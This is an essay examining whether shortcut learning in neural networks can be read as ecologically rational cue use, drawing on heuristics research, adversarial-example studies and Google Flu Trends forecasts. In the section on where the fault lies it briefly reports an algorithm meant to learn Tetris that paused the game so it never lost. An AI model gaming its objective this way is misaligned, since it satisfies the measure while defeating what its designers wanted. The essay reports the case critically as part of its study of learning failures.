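# Shortcut learning in deep networks as ecologically rational cue use

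## Shortcuts, cues and environments

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves a task by a rule that its designers did not intend. A network that labels photographs of cows may rely on the grass around the animals, in which case it will fail on a cow on a beach. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may respond to a metal token that marks the scans of one hospital. Both networks appear accurate as long as the test images resemble the training images. Much of the machine-learning literature treats such rules as failures of learning. The same behaviour can often be described in terms from the psychology of judgment, where a rule of thumb based on one informative cue can be a sensible response to the environment in which a person uses it.

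### How a network comes by its rule

An image classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Engineers show it labelled examples, compare its answers with the labels, and gradually adjust the values to reduce the errors. The
 resulting rule depends on the examples, the network's design and the adjustment procedure, and nobody writes it down. The examples come from a source called the training distribution, which has its own regularities. For example, in most photographs of cows, the cow stands on grass.

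Engineers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is a matched test, or "i.i.d." for independent and identically distributed, because both parts come from the same source. A shifted test, or "o.o.d." for out-of-distribution, uses cases in which some of the regularities have changed, such as cows on beaches. A high score on a matched test is good evidence that the network's rule carries over to new cases from the same source, but not evidence of which rule it has learned.

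In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted decision rules into four nested classes to bring various known failures under one name. Their running example is a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger than the moons, so they contain more white pixels.

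The widest class contains every possible rule, even useless ones such as "Answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. Within it is the class of rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these rely on accidental features of those pictures and fail on new ones from the same source, which is called overfitting. A narrower class contains the rules that also pass a matched test. At least three rules for the toy task do so: going by shape, counting white pixels and going by location. The innermost class contains the intended rule, going by shape, which still works when objects change place or size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the matched test but falls outside the innermost class. It works on data like the training data but fails on data where the intended rule would still work.

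Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on these pictures, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. It did well on the matched test, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when they broke the link between location and label, so it had learned location. This rule is not especially simple, because neither horizontal nor vertical position predicts the label alone and the network had to combine them. A convolutional network could not have learned it, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A cue's availability is how easily a network can extract it from its input, which is separate from how well the cue predicts the answer.

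Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. Which solution counts as intended is, in the paper's phrase, "in the eye of the beholder", although people asked to sort stars from moons typically go by shape. The choice of shifted test also matters. If a test varied only the size of the objects, a rule that counts pixels would fail, but the location rule would still score perfectly. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which solution people wanted and which changes they thought worth testing.

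### Cues and their validity

Psychologists had already seen shortcut learning in animals. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning, where a cue is any property of the input that carries information about the answer.

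In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a measure of how good a cue is. He studied how people use signs they can observe to judge things they can't, as when a shopper judges a banana's ripeness by its colour. He used "ecological validity" to mean the strength of the statistical relationship between the sign and the fact in the person's surroundings, and expressed it in terms of correlation and regression. (Many psychologists now use the phrase to mean the realism of an experiment.) Colour has high ecological validity for ripeness, while a shop's sticker has almost none if ripe and unripe bananas carry it equally often. Brunswik also, in effect, predicted how people would do on a shifted test. He expected those who had learned to weigh cues in one setting to judge less well in another, where the same cues had different ranges and different correlations with one another.

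Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, replaced the correlation with a count. Their task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. A cue discriminates between two cities when it favours one over the other. Among the pairs where it discriminates, let R be the number of pairs in which the favoured city really is larger and W the number in which it is not. The cue's validity is then

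v = R / (R + W)

A worthless cue has a validity of 0.5, the rate of a coin toss, whereas its correlation would be 0. Validity must also be calculated over a stated set of cases. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. The soccer cue discriminates in about 30 per cent of the pairs and is right in 87 per cent of those, so its validity is 0.87. The national-capital cue has a validity of 1.00 but discriminates in only about 2 per cent of the pairs.

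Their decision rule, take-the-best, ranks cues by validity and leaves most of them unused. If a person has heard of only one of the two cities, she picks that one. If she knows both, she checks the most valid cue first. If it favours one city, she stops and chooses that city. Otherwise she moves to the next cue, and she guesses if she runs out. She never adds cues together, so no number of less valid cues can overturn the first one that discriminates. The values below, for four large cities and the five most valid of the nine cues, come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data.

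| Cue | Validity (83 cities) | Cologne | Essen | Stuttgart | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | no | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | no | yes | yes |
| *Population* | | *953,551* | *626,973* | *579,988* | *575,794* |

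The first two cues do not separate Cologne from Essen. The soccer cue favours Cologne, so the search stops there, and the answer is right. The same cue favours Stuttgart over Essen, and that answer is wrong. For Cologne and Stuttgart, the search continues to the fifth cue, which wrongly favours Stuttgart, since Cologne has far more people.

The state-capital cue does even worse. Among these four cities it discriminates in four pairs and points to the smaller city every time, so its validity is 0, compared with 0.77 among all 83. Only the set of cases is different, so a figure for cue validity means little unless the reader knows which cases it was calculated from. The same is true of grass as a cue to cows.

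### One clever cue

Some heuristics use a single well-chosen cue instead of a list. The standard example is how a baseball fielder catches a high ball. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This is simpler than calculating the ball's trajectory, though Richard Dawkins once wrote that the player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations".

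Geometry explains why this works. Leaving aside the height of the player's eyes, the tangent of the gaze angle is the ball's height divided by the player's horizontal distance from it. If the angle stays fixed while the height falls, the distance must shrink in proportion, reaching zero when the ball comes down. The player reaches the landing point without computing where it is, ignoring wind, spin, air resistance and initial speed.

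Real fielders seem to do something slightly more elaborate. Brown University (2010) reported an experiment in which volunteers chased computer-generated fly balls through a virtual environment. The results favoured optical acceleration cancellation, one of three rival theories, and indicated that predicting the landing point plays little part in the catch. In this theory, the fielder monitors how fast the ball climbs in his view, running back if the climb speeds up and forward if it slows down. McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, propose two constraints, one on the rising angle of gaze and one on how fast the fielder turns sideways to keep the ball in view. "One clever cue" therefore slightly oversimplifies catching, but a player can still do well by using one or two visible quantities to guide his running, without modelling what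 causes them.

### Rational for an environment

In this literature, a heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses some of the information and ignores the rest. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that the success of a cognitive process depends on how well it fits the relevant structure of the environment, and that no process is rational or irrational in itself. This fit is called ecological rationality. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the computing capacity of the person facing it.

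The older standard, logical consistency, requires a reasoner to respect the laws of logic and probability in every setting. By this standard, someone who judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A has reasoned badly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a variant of take-the-best that checks cues in random order and can produce such circular judgments. In their simulations it averaged 64.7 per cent correct, about one percentage point below the 65.8 per cent averaged by the best methods, which included take-the-best and a weighted sum of the cues. Someone who cares about getting city sizes right has little reason to mind the inconsistency, but someone who has to defend a whole ranking might mind a good deal. Accuracy alone does not settle which of them is right about what good reasoning is.

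A rule that ignores information can sometimes predict better than one that uses all of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting a method's prediction error into parts: total error = bias² + variance + noise. If a method is fitted to many different samples from the same source, bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of the fitted patterns, variance is the scatter of the individual fits around that average, and noise is the error that no method can remove. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves came closer to the 30 points, but the error on other days fell at first and then rose, and it was lowest for a fairly simple curve. In a second, artificial example, where they knew the true pattern, a curve too simple to match it still predicted better than a very flexible one, because the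 flexible curve fitted the noise in each sample. Take-the-best benefits in the same way because it does not estimate how the cues depend on one another, so it has fewer estimates to get wrong when data are scarce.

The practical evidence for this is good, though it comes largely from the programme's own advocates. Across 20 data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton reviewed, multiple regression fitted the known cases better than take-the-best but predicted new ones worse. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. The comparison with a small neural network is more disputed. An independent team found that take-the-best matched or beat the network on the city task when the training sample covered up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Brighton later reanalysed the contest, scoring each method only on cities outside its training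 sample, and found take-the-best ahead at every sample size. The advantage depends on the environment. In one artificial setting that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, a version of the rule that takes some account of dependencies between cues did better than the plain one. All of these are matched tests, and the argument from bias and variance likewise concerns only new cases from the same source, so it does not establish what happens when the source changes.

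Geirhos and colleagues describe the network that sorted stars from moons as having taken a shortcut, and they treat shortcuts as something to avoid. In the psychologists' terms, the network relied on a cue whose validity in the training distribution was 1.00, as high as that of shape, and nothing in its training examples favored another cue. The adaptive reading is the view that a network's shortcuts are ecologically rational cue use, relative to the training distribution. The toy case already raises a question that this view has to answer: if a shortcut is a valid cue in its training distribution, in what sense is using it a mistake?

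## The case for reading shortcuts as adaptive cue use

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, state the adaptive reading explicitly. They mainly propose that engineers should build counterparts of human cognitive biases into learning systems, but they also suggest that networks have already developed one such bias, shortcut learning, without any engineer intending it. They describe the paper as tentative and ran no experiment to test this conjecture.

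They start from a network that classified chest X-rays by a metal token on one hospital's scans and failed on scans from another hospital. They accept that this is a problem, since the network had learned nothing about pneumonia, but they compare the token to the single cue in the gaze heuristic. The network's rule was very accurate on further scans from the same hospital, so it suited the environment the network had been given. They make the same argument about a network trained on cows in meadows, which they call "perfectly adapted to this task", and they treat classifying cows on beaches as a different task.

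They explain the failure at the new hospital by drawing on the psychology of human bias. People acquire heuristics through evolution and experience, and these heuristics depend on regularities in people's usual environments. On the ecological view, a bias does harm only when those regularities are missing, as in an artificial laboratory task or a changed culture, or when the person lacks the relevant expertise. The network's training set corresponds to the environment that shaped the heuristic, and the new hospital corresponds to an unfamiliar one.

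Fabi and Hagendorff conclude that the error lies with the experimenters, who supplied a data set with too little variety. They borrow the example of a student who crams for a test. Cramming may be sensible if the student wants a good grade, and it would be odd to blame the student because the teacher wanted understanding. They add that a more thorough understanding is still worth aiming for in algorithms. They also think shortcuts have contributed to the success of image classification, though they don't estimate how much.

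This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of their paper, where they recommend heuristics for unstable environments because a complex model tied to past data adapts slowly. In one of their examples, Google Flu Trends, a forecasting system that used 45 variables from 50 million search queries, predicted less well than a simple rule based on recent observations. That rule did well in a changing environment, whereas the X-ray network failed as soon as its environment changed. The comparison with heuristics therefore supports a claim about fit to a fixed environment, but the network lacks the robustness that makes heuristics attractive in unstable ones.

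### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks use cues that people can see once they are pointed out, such as hospital tokens and grass, but they also use cues that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations often work by changing patterns that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations.

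They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the training distribution. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, so when the two classes are equally common this average is simply the correlation between feature and label, which is close to Brunswik's measure of a cue. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

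E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. A rule that relies on such features is a shortcut, because it fails on slightly altered images that people still classify correctly.

To find out whether these features predict anything by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They took each training image, chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and gave it the target's label. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", along with a faint pattern that the network associates with cats. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, each image is made up of 3,072 numbers. The permitted change, spread evenly, comes to about 0.9 per cent of the brightness range for each number. The researchers then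 trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a randomly chosen target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same target label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness in the random-target results. Random labels are uncorrelated with the images' original visible features, but the alteration can nudge those features slightly towards the target, and a network might learn from the nudge. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree, and say this was one reason they included fixed targets. If every dog is labelled "cat",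 a network that goes by visible features will call ordinary dogs cats and score badly. The fixed-target result of 43.7 per cent is therefore lower than the random-target result, but more convincing.

Ilyas and colleagues also provide some support for attributing shortcuts to the training data. They built another training set by adjusting unrelated images until they matched the originals on the features used by an especially robust network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was 85.4 per cent accurate on normal CIFAR-10 tests, and 48.2 per cent accurate when an adversary could make small changes to the test images. A network trained the same way on the original images scored 95.3 and 4.5 per cent. With only the training data changed, the new network relied far less on fragile cues.

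Even so, Engstrom and colleagues decline to say that the data set alone is responsible, since some network designs may be unable to learn some of the patterns in it. In the toy task of stars and moons, for example, a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule. It also seems harsh to blame experimenters for failing to vary a pattern they could not see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such patterns because their perception is not sharp enough, or because they cannot grasp features spread across a whole image. In that case the network resembles the rats that smelled the paint in their maze. But these patterns may be less alien than they seem. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns associated with the ones people recognise, while others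 respond to artefacts of the data set.

Some adversarial examples involve no valid cue. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images to fool one network while ten others trained for the same task still classified them correctly. Under one common measure of the size of a change, 1.7 per cent of these attacks also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 82.5 per cent of attacks made with the usual method. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment, networks trained on his images scored 2.8 per cent on ordinary images with correct labels, compared with 33.2 per cent for the usual method, so his alterations had contained almost nothing that a network could learn from.

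Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple rule could have withstood changes of 0.9 to each pixel on his scale. He trained the network until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the examples, including the wrongly labelled ones, and changes of 0.01 were then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network was robust. Fragility of this kind is not ecologically rational. Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also arise from such faults, and claim only that useful but fragile features account for some of them. The adaptive reading can explain those examples, but the rest need ordinary explanations of bad learning.

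### Heuristics and regression on one scale

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) show in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that, for simple problems, heuristics and statistical learners differ in degree. This helps answer the objection that heuristics and networks are too different to compare because a heuristic leaves information out while a statistical learner weighs everything. The paper uses Bayesian models, in which a learner starts with a prior, an assumption about how cues relate to outcomes, and revises it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data can change it.

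Linear regression gives each cue a weight and adjusts the weights for overlap between cues. For example, a football team's league position and its recent goals carry much of the same information, and regression takes this into account. Take-the-best judges each cue separately. Parpart and colleagues built a model whose prior suppresses information about overlap. When the prior has no strength, the model gives the same answers as regression. As the strength grows towards infinity, the weight w of each cue comes to depend only on that cue's own validity v:

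w = 2v − 1

A worthless cue has a weight of 0, and a perfect cue has a weight of 1. The model computes each cue's contribution to the comparison and chooses the option favoured by the largest contribution. For example, when Cologne and Düsseldorf are compared using the table of German cities, the soccer cue has a validity of 0.87 and contributes 0.74 in favour of Cologne. The state-capital cue has a validity of 0.77 and contributes 0.54 in favour of Düsseldorf. The other three cues do not separate the two cities. The model correctly chooses Cologne, as would take-the-best.

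Parpart and colleagues tested models of this kind on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. On all 20, a prior of intermediate strength, between the heuristic and regression, performed best. In an additional analysis of one set, where the task was to say which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 pairs of houses but lost to it after training on 100. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because they act as strong priors that suit the environment, and that discarding information is never better than giving it the right weight. *Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this idea into a practical method that fits a heuristic first and then pulls the regression weights towards it.

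This work gives the adaptive reading mixed support. It removes an objection in principle to asking whether a statistical learner behaves like a heuristic, because one family of models can contain both. But on this analysis, neglecting cues helps only as a rough way of weighting them, so neglect alone doesn't show that a network is using cues adaptively. The work also leaves open how deep networks behave, because its models are much simpler. They handle between 3 and 18 ready-made cues, whereas an image classifier has to find its own cues among thousands of pixel values.

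### Process and behaviour

The more serious objection is that an ordinary image classifier doesn't work the way a heuristic does. Take-the-best has rules for searching through the cues, stopping the search and making the decision. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's *Heuristic decision making* (2011) accordingly classes heuristics as cognitive processes. The classifier has a decision rule of a sort, but it neither searches nor stops. It uses every pixel and doesn't end the calculation early when the image contains a metal token.

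Fabi and Hagendorff themselves observe, shortly before discussing shortcuts, that artificial neural networks take all available information into account. They liken networks to autistic people, who in the studies they cite use fewer heuristics and tend to overthink routine decisions, and they argue that networks would benefit from added heuristics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has developed a one-clever-cue heuristic on its own.

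The two statements are compatible only if "ignoring" a cue can mean either not looking at it or looking at it and giving it no weight. A network might process every pixel in a photograph of a cow and still produce an answer that depends almost entirely on the grass. Similarly, the model of Parpart and colleagues gives the same answers as take-the-best when its prior is extremely strong, but it calculates the contribution of every cue instead of stopping early.

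The adaptive reading could mean either of two things. One is a claim about process, that the network carries out a heuristic. This is wrong for ordinary image classifiers, which have no search or stopping rule and save no effort by relying on one cue. Fabi and Hagendorff could drop this claim without weakening their argument much. They already grant that computers do not share the limits of human brains, and they follow Gigerenzer's group in treating accuracy as the main benefit of heuristics and saved effort as a by-product.

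The other claim, about behaviour, is that the network's answers depend on cues that are valid in its training distribution. The objection doesn't refute this claim, which doesn't require the network to use a single cue. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the usual kind of alteration, the new network's answers matched the invisible patterns on 33.2 per cent of ordinary test images and the visible features on 27.3 per cent. That looks more like a mixture of cues than like take-the-best.

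Claims about process are hard to establish for people too. Parpart and colleagues suggest that heuristics may fit human choices only because they approximate a strategy that uses all the information but gives some of it less weight. If so, a person and a network could behave alike even though neither uses the heuristic that describes their behaviour.

Performing well in one environment may not be enough to justify a method. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, argue that many biases in AI systems are harmless, but they distinguish errors in representing the world from departures from a good procedure. For example, they consider it worrying when a person picks a tool because it is familiar, even if the tool is among the most accurate for the job, because the habit is likely to cause problems over a long run of varied tasks. A defender of the adaptive reading can accept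 this, since a rule that suits one hospital may be a poor choice for a network that doctors will use in fifty.

### What the reading predicts

The behavioural claim may be true by definition, since every shortcut works on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The adaptive reading adds to this only if it predicts which cues a network will use and how much it will rely on each.

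If shortcut learning is adaptive cue use, a network should rely more on cues that are more valid. For example, if an experimenter raises the share of cow photographs in the training set that contain grass from 70 to 95 per cent, and leaves the other cues alone, the network should come to depend more on grass. Ilyas and colleagues' simplified model of training behaves this way because its features differ only in usefulness. In real networks, cue availability may matter as well. In the task of stars and moons, location and shape both had a validity of 1.00, so validity could not have predicted the outcome. A more revealing test would use an easy cue that is less valid than a difficult one. If a network relied on the easy cue and neglected the better one, despite having enough examples to learn it, that would count against the adaptive reading.

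Cue use should also differ between domains, so two networks of the same design should learn different shortcuts when their training data contain different regularities. A preference that persisted regardless of the training data would have to come from the network's design or the training procedure, and it would be adaptive only where it happened to suit the data.

Finally, the network should fail where the cue fails. A classifier that relies on grass should do badly with cows on beaches and well with cows in meadows, even in unusual poses. Its mistakes should also follow the cue, so that it tends to label other animals on grass as cows. The clearest test is a cue conflict, in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers, so the network's answer shows which cue it used. Errors that follow no cue, like those of the network that had memorised wrong labels for black and white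 squares, would suggest that the network had simply learned badly.

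## The case against the adaptive reading

A hospital buys a pneumonia detector to find out which patients have pneumonia. If the detector responds to a metal token on the scans instead, most machine-learning researchers would say that it doesn't do its job, however well it scored on test data that resembled its training data. They judge a rule by the task its designers intended. Some psychologists who study heuristics value simple rules because such rules can keep working when circumstances change. They object to shortcuts because shortcuts tend to stop working then.

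### The intended task

Researchers use data sets to test for abilities. They built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to measure object recognition. Geirhos and colleagues point out that reproducing its labels is not impressive in itself, since a lookup table could do that. A data set is useful only as long as a high score on it is good evidence of the ability, and a network that uses a shortcut can score high without having the ability. On this view, calling a network well adapted to its training data credits it with something other than the ability researchers wanted to measure.

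A shortcut can arise only if the data contain an unintended way of getting the right answers and the training procedure allows it. The first condition usually holds because many of the regularities that make shortcuts possible occur naturally. Cows and sheep do graze on grass, for example, and a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more data from the same kind of source seldom helps, because the association between cows and grass is as strong in a million such photographs as in a thousand.

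The second condition holds because most classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. They don't have to learn what a typical cow looks like or how its parts fit together, so any feature that separates cows from the other classes will do. The usual measure of error makes this worse. For one training photograph, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The photograph's push on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p. If the grass alone brings p up to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5, and little remains to make the network learn about the animal. Geirhos and colleagues mention a modified measure that can force networks to use all the available information. They also compare this behaviour to the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second,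 equally good signal predicts it too.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a network that relies on shortcuts does generalise, but not in the direction people intended. They already accept that the network has learned a valid cue, so demonstrating this, as Ilyas and colleagues did with relabelled images, does not easily answer their criticism.

### Where the fault lies

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer and that the training data cannot reveal it. A defender of the adaptive reading can argue from this that the network that sorted stars from moons had no way to avoid its mistake.

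Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the training data, the network's design, the measure of error and the procedure that adjusts the network. Researchers have blocked particular shortcuts by changing the data, and photographs of cows on beaches would have weakened the link between cows and grass in the same way. But two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs if they are adjusted differently. The usual procedures favour simple functions. Large adjustments at each step tend to produce simple patterns shared by many examples, while small ones make it easier for the network to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

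Sometimes more varied data would not help either, because the designers have specified the wrong goal. One algorithm meant to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost. A hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past human decisions, came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, since the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. A larger sample of the same decisions would presumably have taught it the same preference, because the labels recorded whom people had chosen, while the designers wanted to find strong candidates.

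People choose the photographs, the labels, the measure of error and the network's design, so it seems fair to blame the designers, as Fabi and Hagendorff do, although they concentrate on the lack of variety in the data. However, the machine-learning position does not depend on blaming anyone. The concessions are reasons not to blame the network, but they do not make its rule any better. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is inaccurate even though nobody blames the scale. People decide what a rule is for, but whether it serves that purpose is a matter of fact.

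The concession about training data applies only where two cues agree in every training example, as in the toy task. If the training set contains enough cows on beaches to show that the animal is the better cue, the data do favour one rule over the other.

### The stable-world principle

The objection from heuristics research is more awkward, because the adaptive reading borrows its main idea from that field. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, as in a lottery, people know every possible outcome and its probability, whereas under uncertainty things can change unexpectedly and nobody can list every outcome. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess and Go. He argues that human intelligence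 evolved to deal with uncertainty, and that it does so largely through heuristics.

He gives the example of predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. In data from 165,000 cases, a scoring rule that used only the defendant's age and number of earlier failures to appear matched machine-learning models that used all 64 available facts.

Gigerenzer also argues that real prediction is "out-of-population", which means forecasting for a different population or for a future that may differ from the past. He excludes fitting a model to known data, and he excludes "out-of-sample" prediction, where the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. A matched test measures out-of-sample prediction. By definition, a shortcut fails at out-of-population prediction in at least some populations where the intended rule would succeed.

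The same standard weakens some of the evidence for heuristics, since Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparisons of take-the-best with regression were also matched tests. There is some evidence, though, that simple rules still work well in new populations. When researchers trained models on one population of cancer patients and used them to predict survival in another, giving every variable equal weight worked as well as two standard kinds of regression that guard against overfitting. Gigerenzer suggests that equal weights help most when an algorithm developed in one hospital is used in others, which is the situation in which the X-ray network failed.

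### Google Flu Trends and the recency heuristic

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. Google's engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008. In that test, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official weekly figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Correlation can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, since predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

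When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated flu-related visits for months. It had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, so season had in effect become a shortcut, a cue that held throughout the training years and failed when an epidemic began in spring. The engineers raised the number of variables from 45 to about 160, and the new version overestimated visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google updated the system twice more and shut it down in 2015.

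Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with a rule called the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's:

p(t) = o(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the prediction for week t and o(t − 1) is the official figure for the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. But these results use the CDC's final figures, which a forecaster would not have had at the time, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the figures as first reported, for the weeks where they could get them.

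| Forecast | Average error (percentage points) | Average error as a share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.27 | 13% |
| Linear regression on last week's figure | 0.24 | 12% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.42 | 20% |
| Zero every week | 1.94 | 100% |

The heuristic still beats Google comfortably, though by less than before, and the regression does slightly better on both measures. The comparison also favours the heuristic because the heuristic uses official data that arrives late. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so the heuristic can't make its forecast until the current week is almost over. Google Flu Trends updated its estimate every day without waiting for the official report. The result shows that Google's system was poor at its job, but part of the heuristic's advantage came from official data that the searches were meant to anticipate.

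In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the economist Jennifer Castle accepts that the recency heuristic did well, but argues that this was because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose flu-related visits have averaged 2 per cent and the average suddenly jumps to 5 per cent. A model with the old average built in will be about 3 points too low every week until somebody updates it. The recency heuristic makes that error once, then forecasts from the new level. However, it also carries over the random noise in last week's figure. If the noise in each week is independent and has variance σ², the error of the recency forecast has variance 2σ², twice as much as if the forecaster knew the true average.

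Castle points out that a model that always predicts the same number is about as simple as a model can be, but is usually useless for this kind of data. Complex models can also be adaptive. The winner of one large forecasting competition combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight. The recency heuristic cannot keep up with an exponentially growing epidemic. In a reply to commentaries, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) developed a second heuristic, based on the most recent trend, which seems a sensible answer to this problem. But Gigerenzer himself reports a study in which a neural network was the best predictor of flu three to four weeks ahead, although no model beat recency at one to two weeks.

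Castle's explanation fits the evidence better, because the regression in the table also did well using the same recent figure, even though it is not a heuristic. Her explanation also makes the objection to the adaptive reading more precise. A classifier that relies on grass to identify cows may be as frugal as the recency heuristic, in that its answers depend on one cue. But last week's flu level is a good guide to this week's in both an ordinary winter and a swine-flu summer, and the heuristic uses a new reading every week. Grass is a good guide to cows only in some places, and a classifier doesn't adjust to new places once its training has ended.

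### Yellow stripes and school buses

Gigerenzer also objects to comparing image networks with human minds. In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he says that a child can recognise American school buses after seeing only one or a few, while a deep network needs thousands of pictures and may still mistake horizontal yellow stripes for a school bus.

Slate (2015) described an experiment in which researchers evolved images that networks would confidently mislabel. The networks of the time identified alternating yellow and black stripes as a school bus and wavy blue and orange lines as a starfish. They also identified familiar objects in images that looked like pure static to people.

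The stripes and the static support different conclusions. A school bus does look like bands of yellow and black if you squint, so the network had probably learned a cue that works well on photographs of buses. The adaptive reading predicts this kind of error. The errors on static have no such explanation, at least none that people can see. But static is also a doubtful test. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test on shifted data must have a well-defined intended solution, and they give white noise as an example that lacks one. A network that must choose from a fixed list of objects has no right answer to give for static, although it should not be confident in a wrong one.

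People may find adversarial images less baffling than Gigerenzer suggests. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can interpret such images, including nonsense patterns that machines classify as familiar objects. But working out how a machine will label a pattern is different from mistaking the pattern for a bus. Similar answers also don't establish that people and networks use similar methods. Bowers, Evans and colleagues (2022) argue that networks can predict human responses to images well while having little in common with biological vision.

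The school bus example does not fit the stable-world principle well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues list face recognition among the relatively stable problems where complex models succeed, and school buses are surely no less stable than faces. The researchers who made the stripes tested the networks on images far from the photographs used in training, but buses themselves had not changed. A task can be stable even when the training data cover only a small part of it, and the principle, which concerns how the world changes, does not distinguish poor coverage from instability.

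### Does the label explain anything?

If passing a matched test is enough to make a rule ecologically rational, the label is trivial, because every shortcut passes by definition. The label would also apply to all three rules that solve the stars-and-moons task, not only to the one the network learned.

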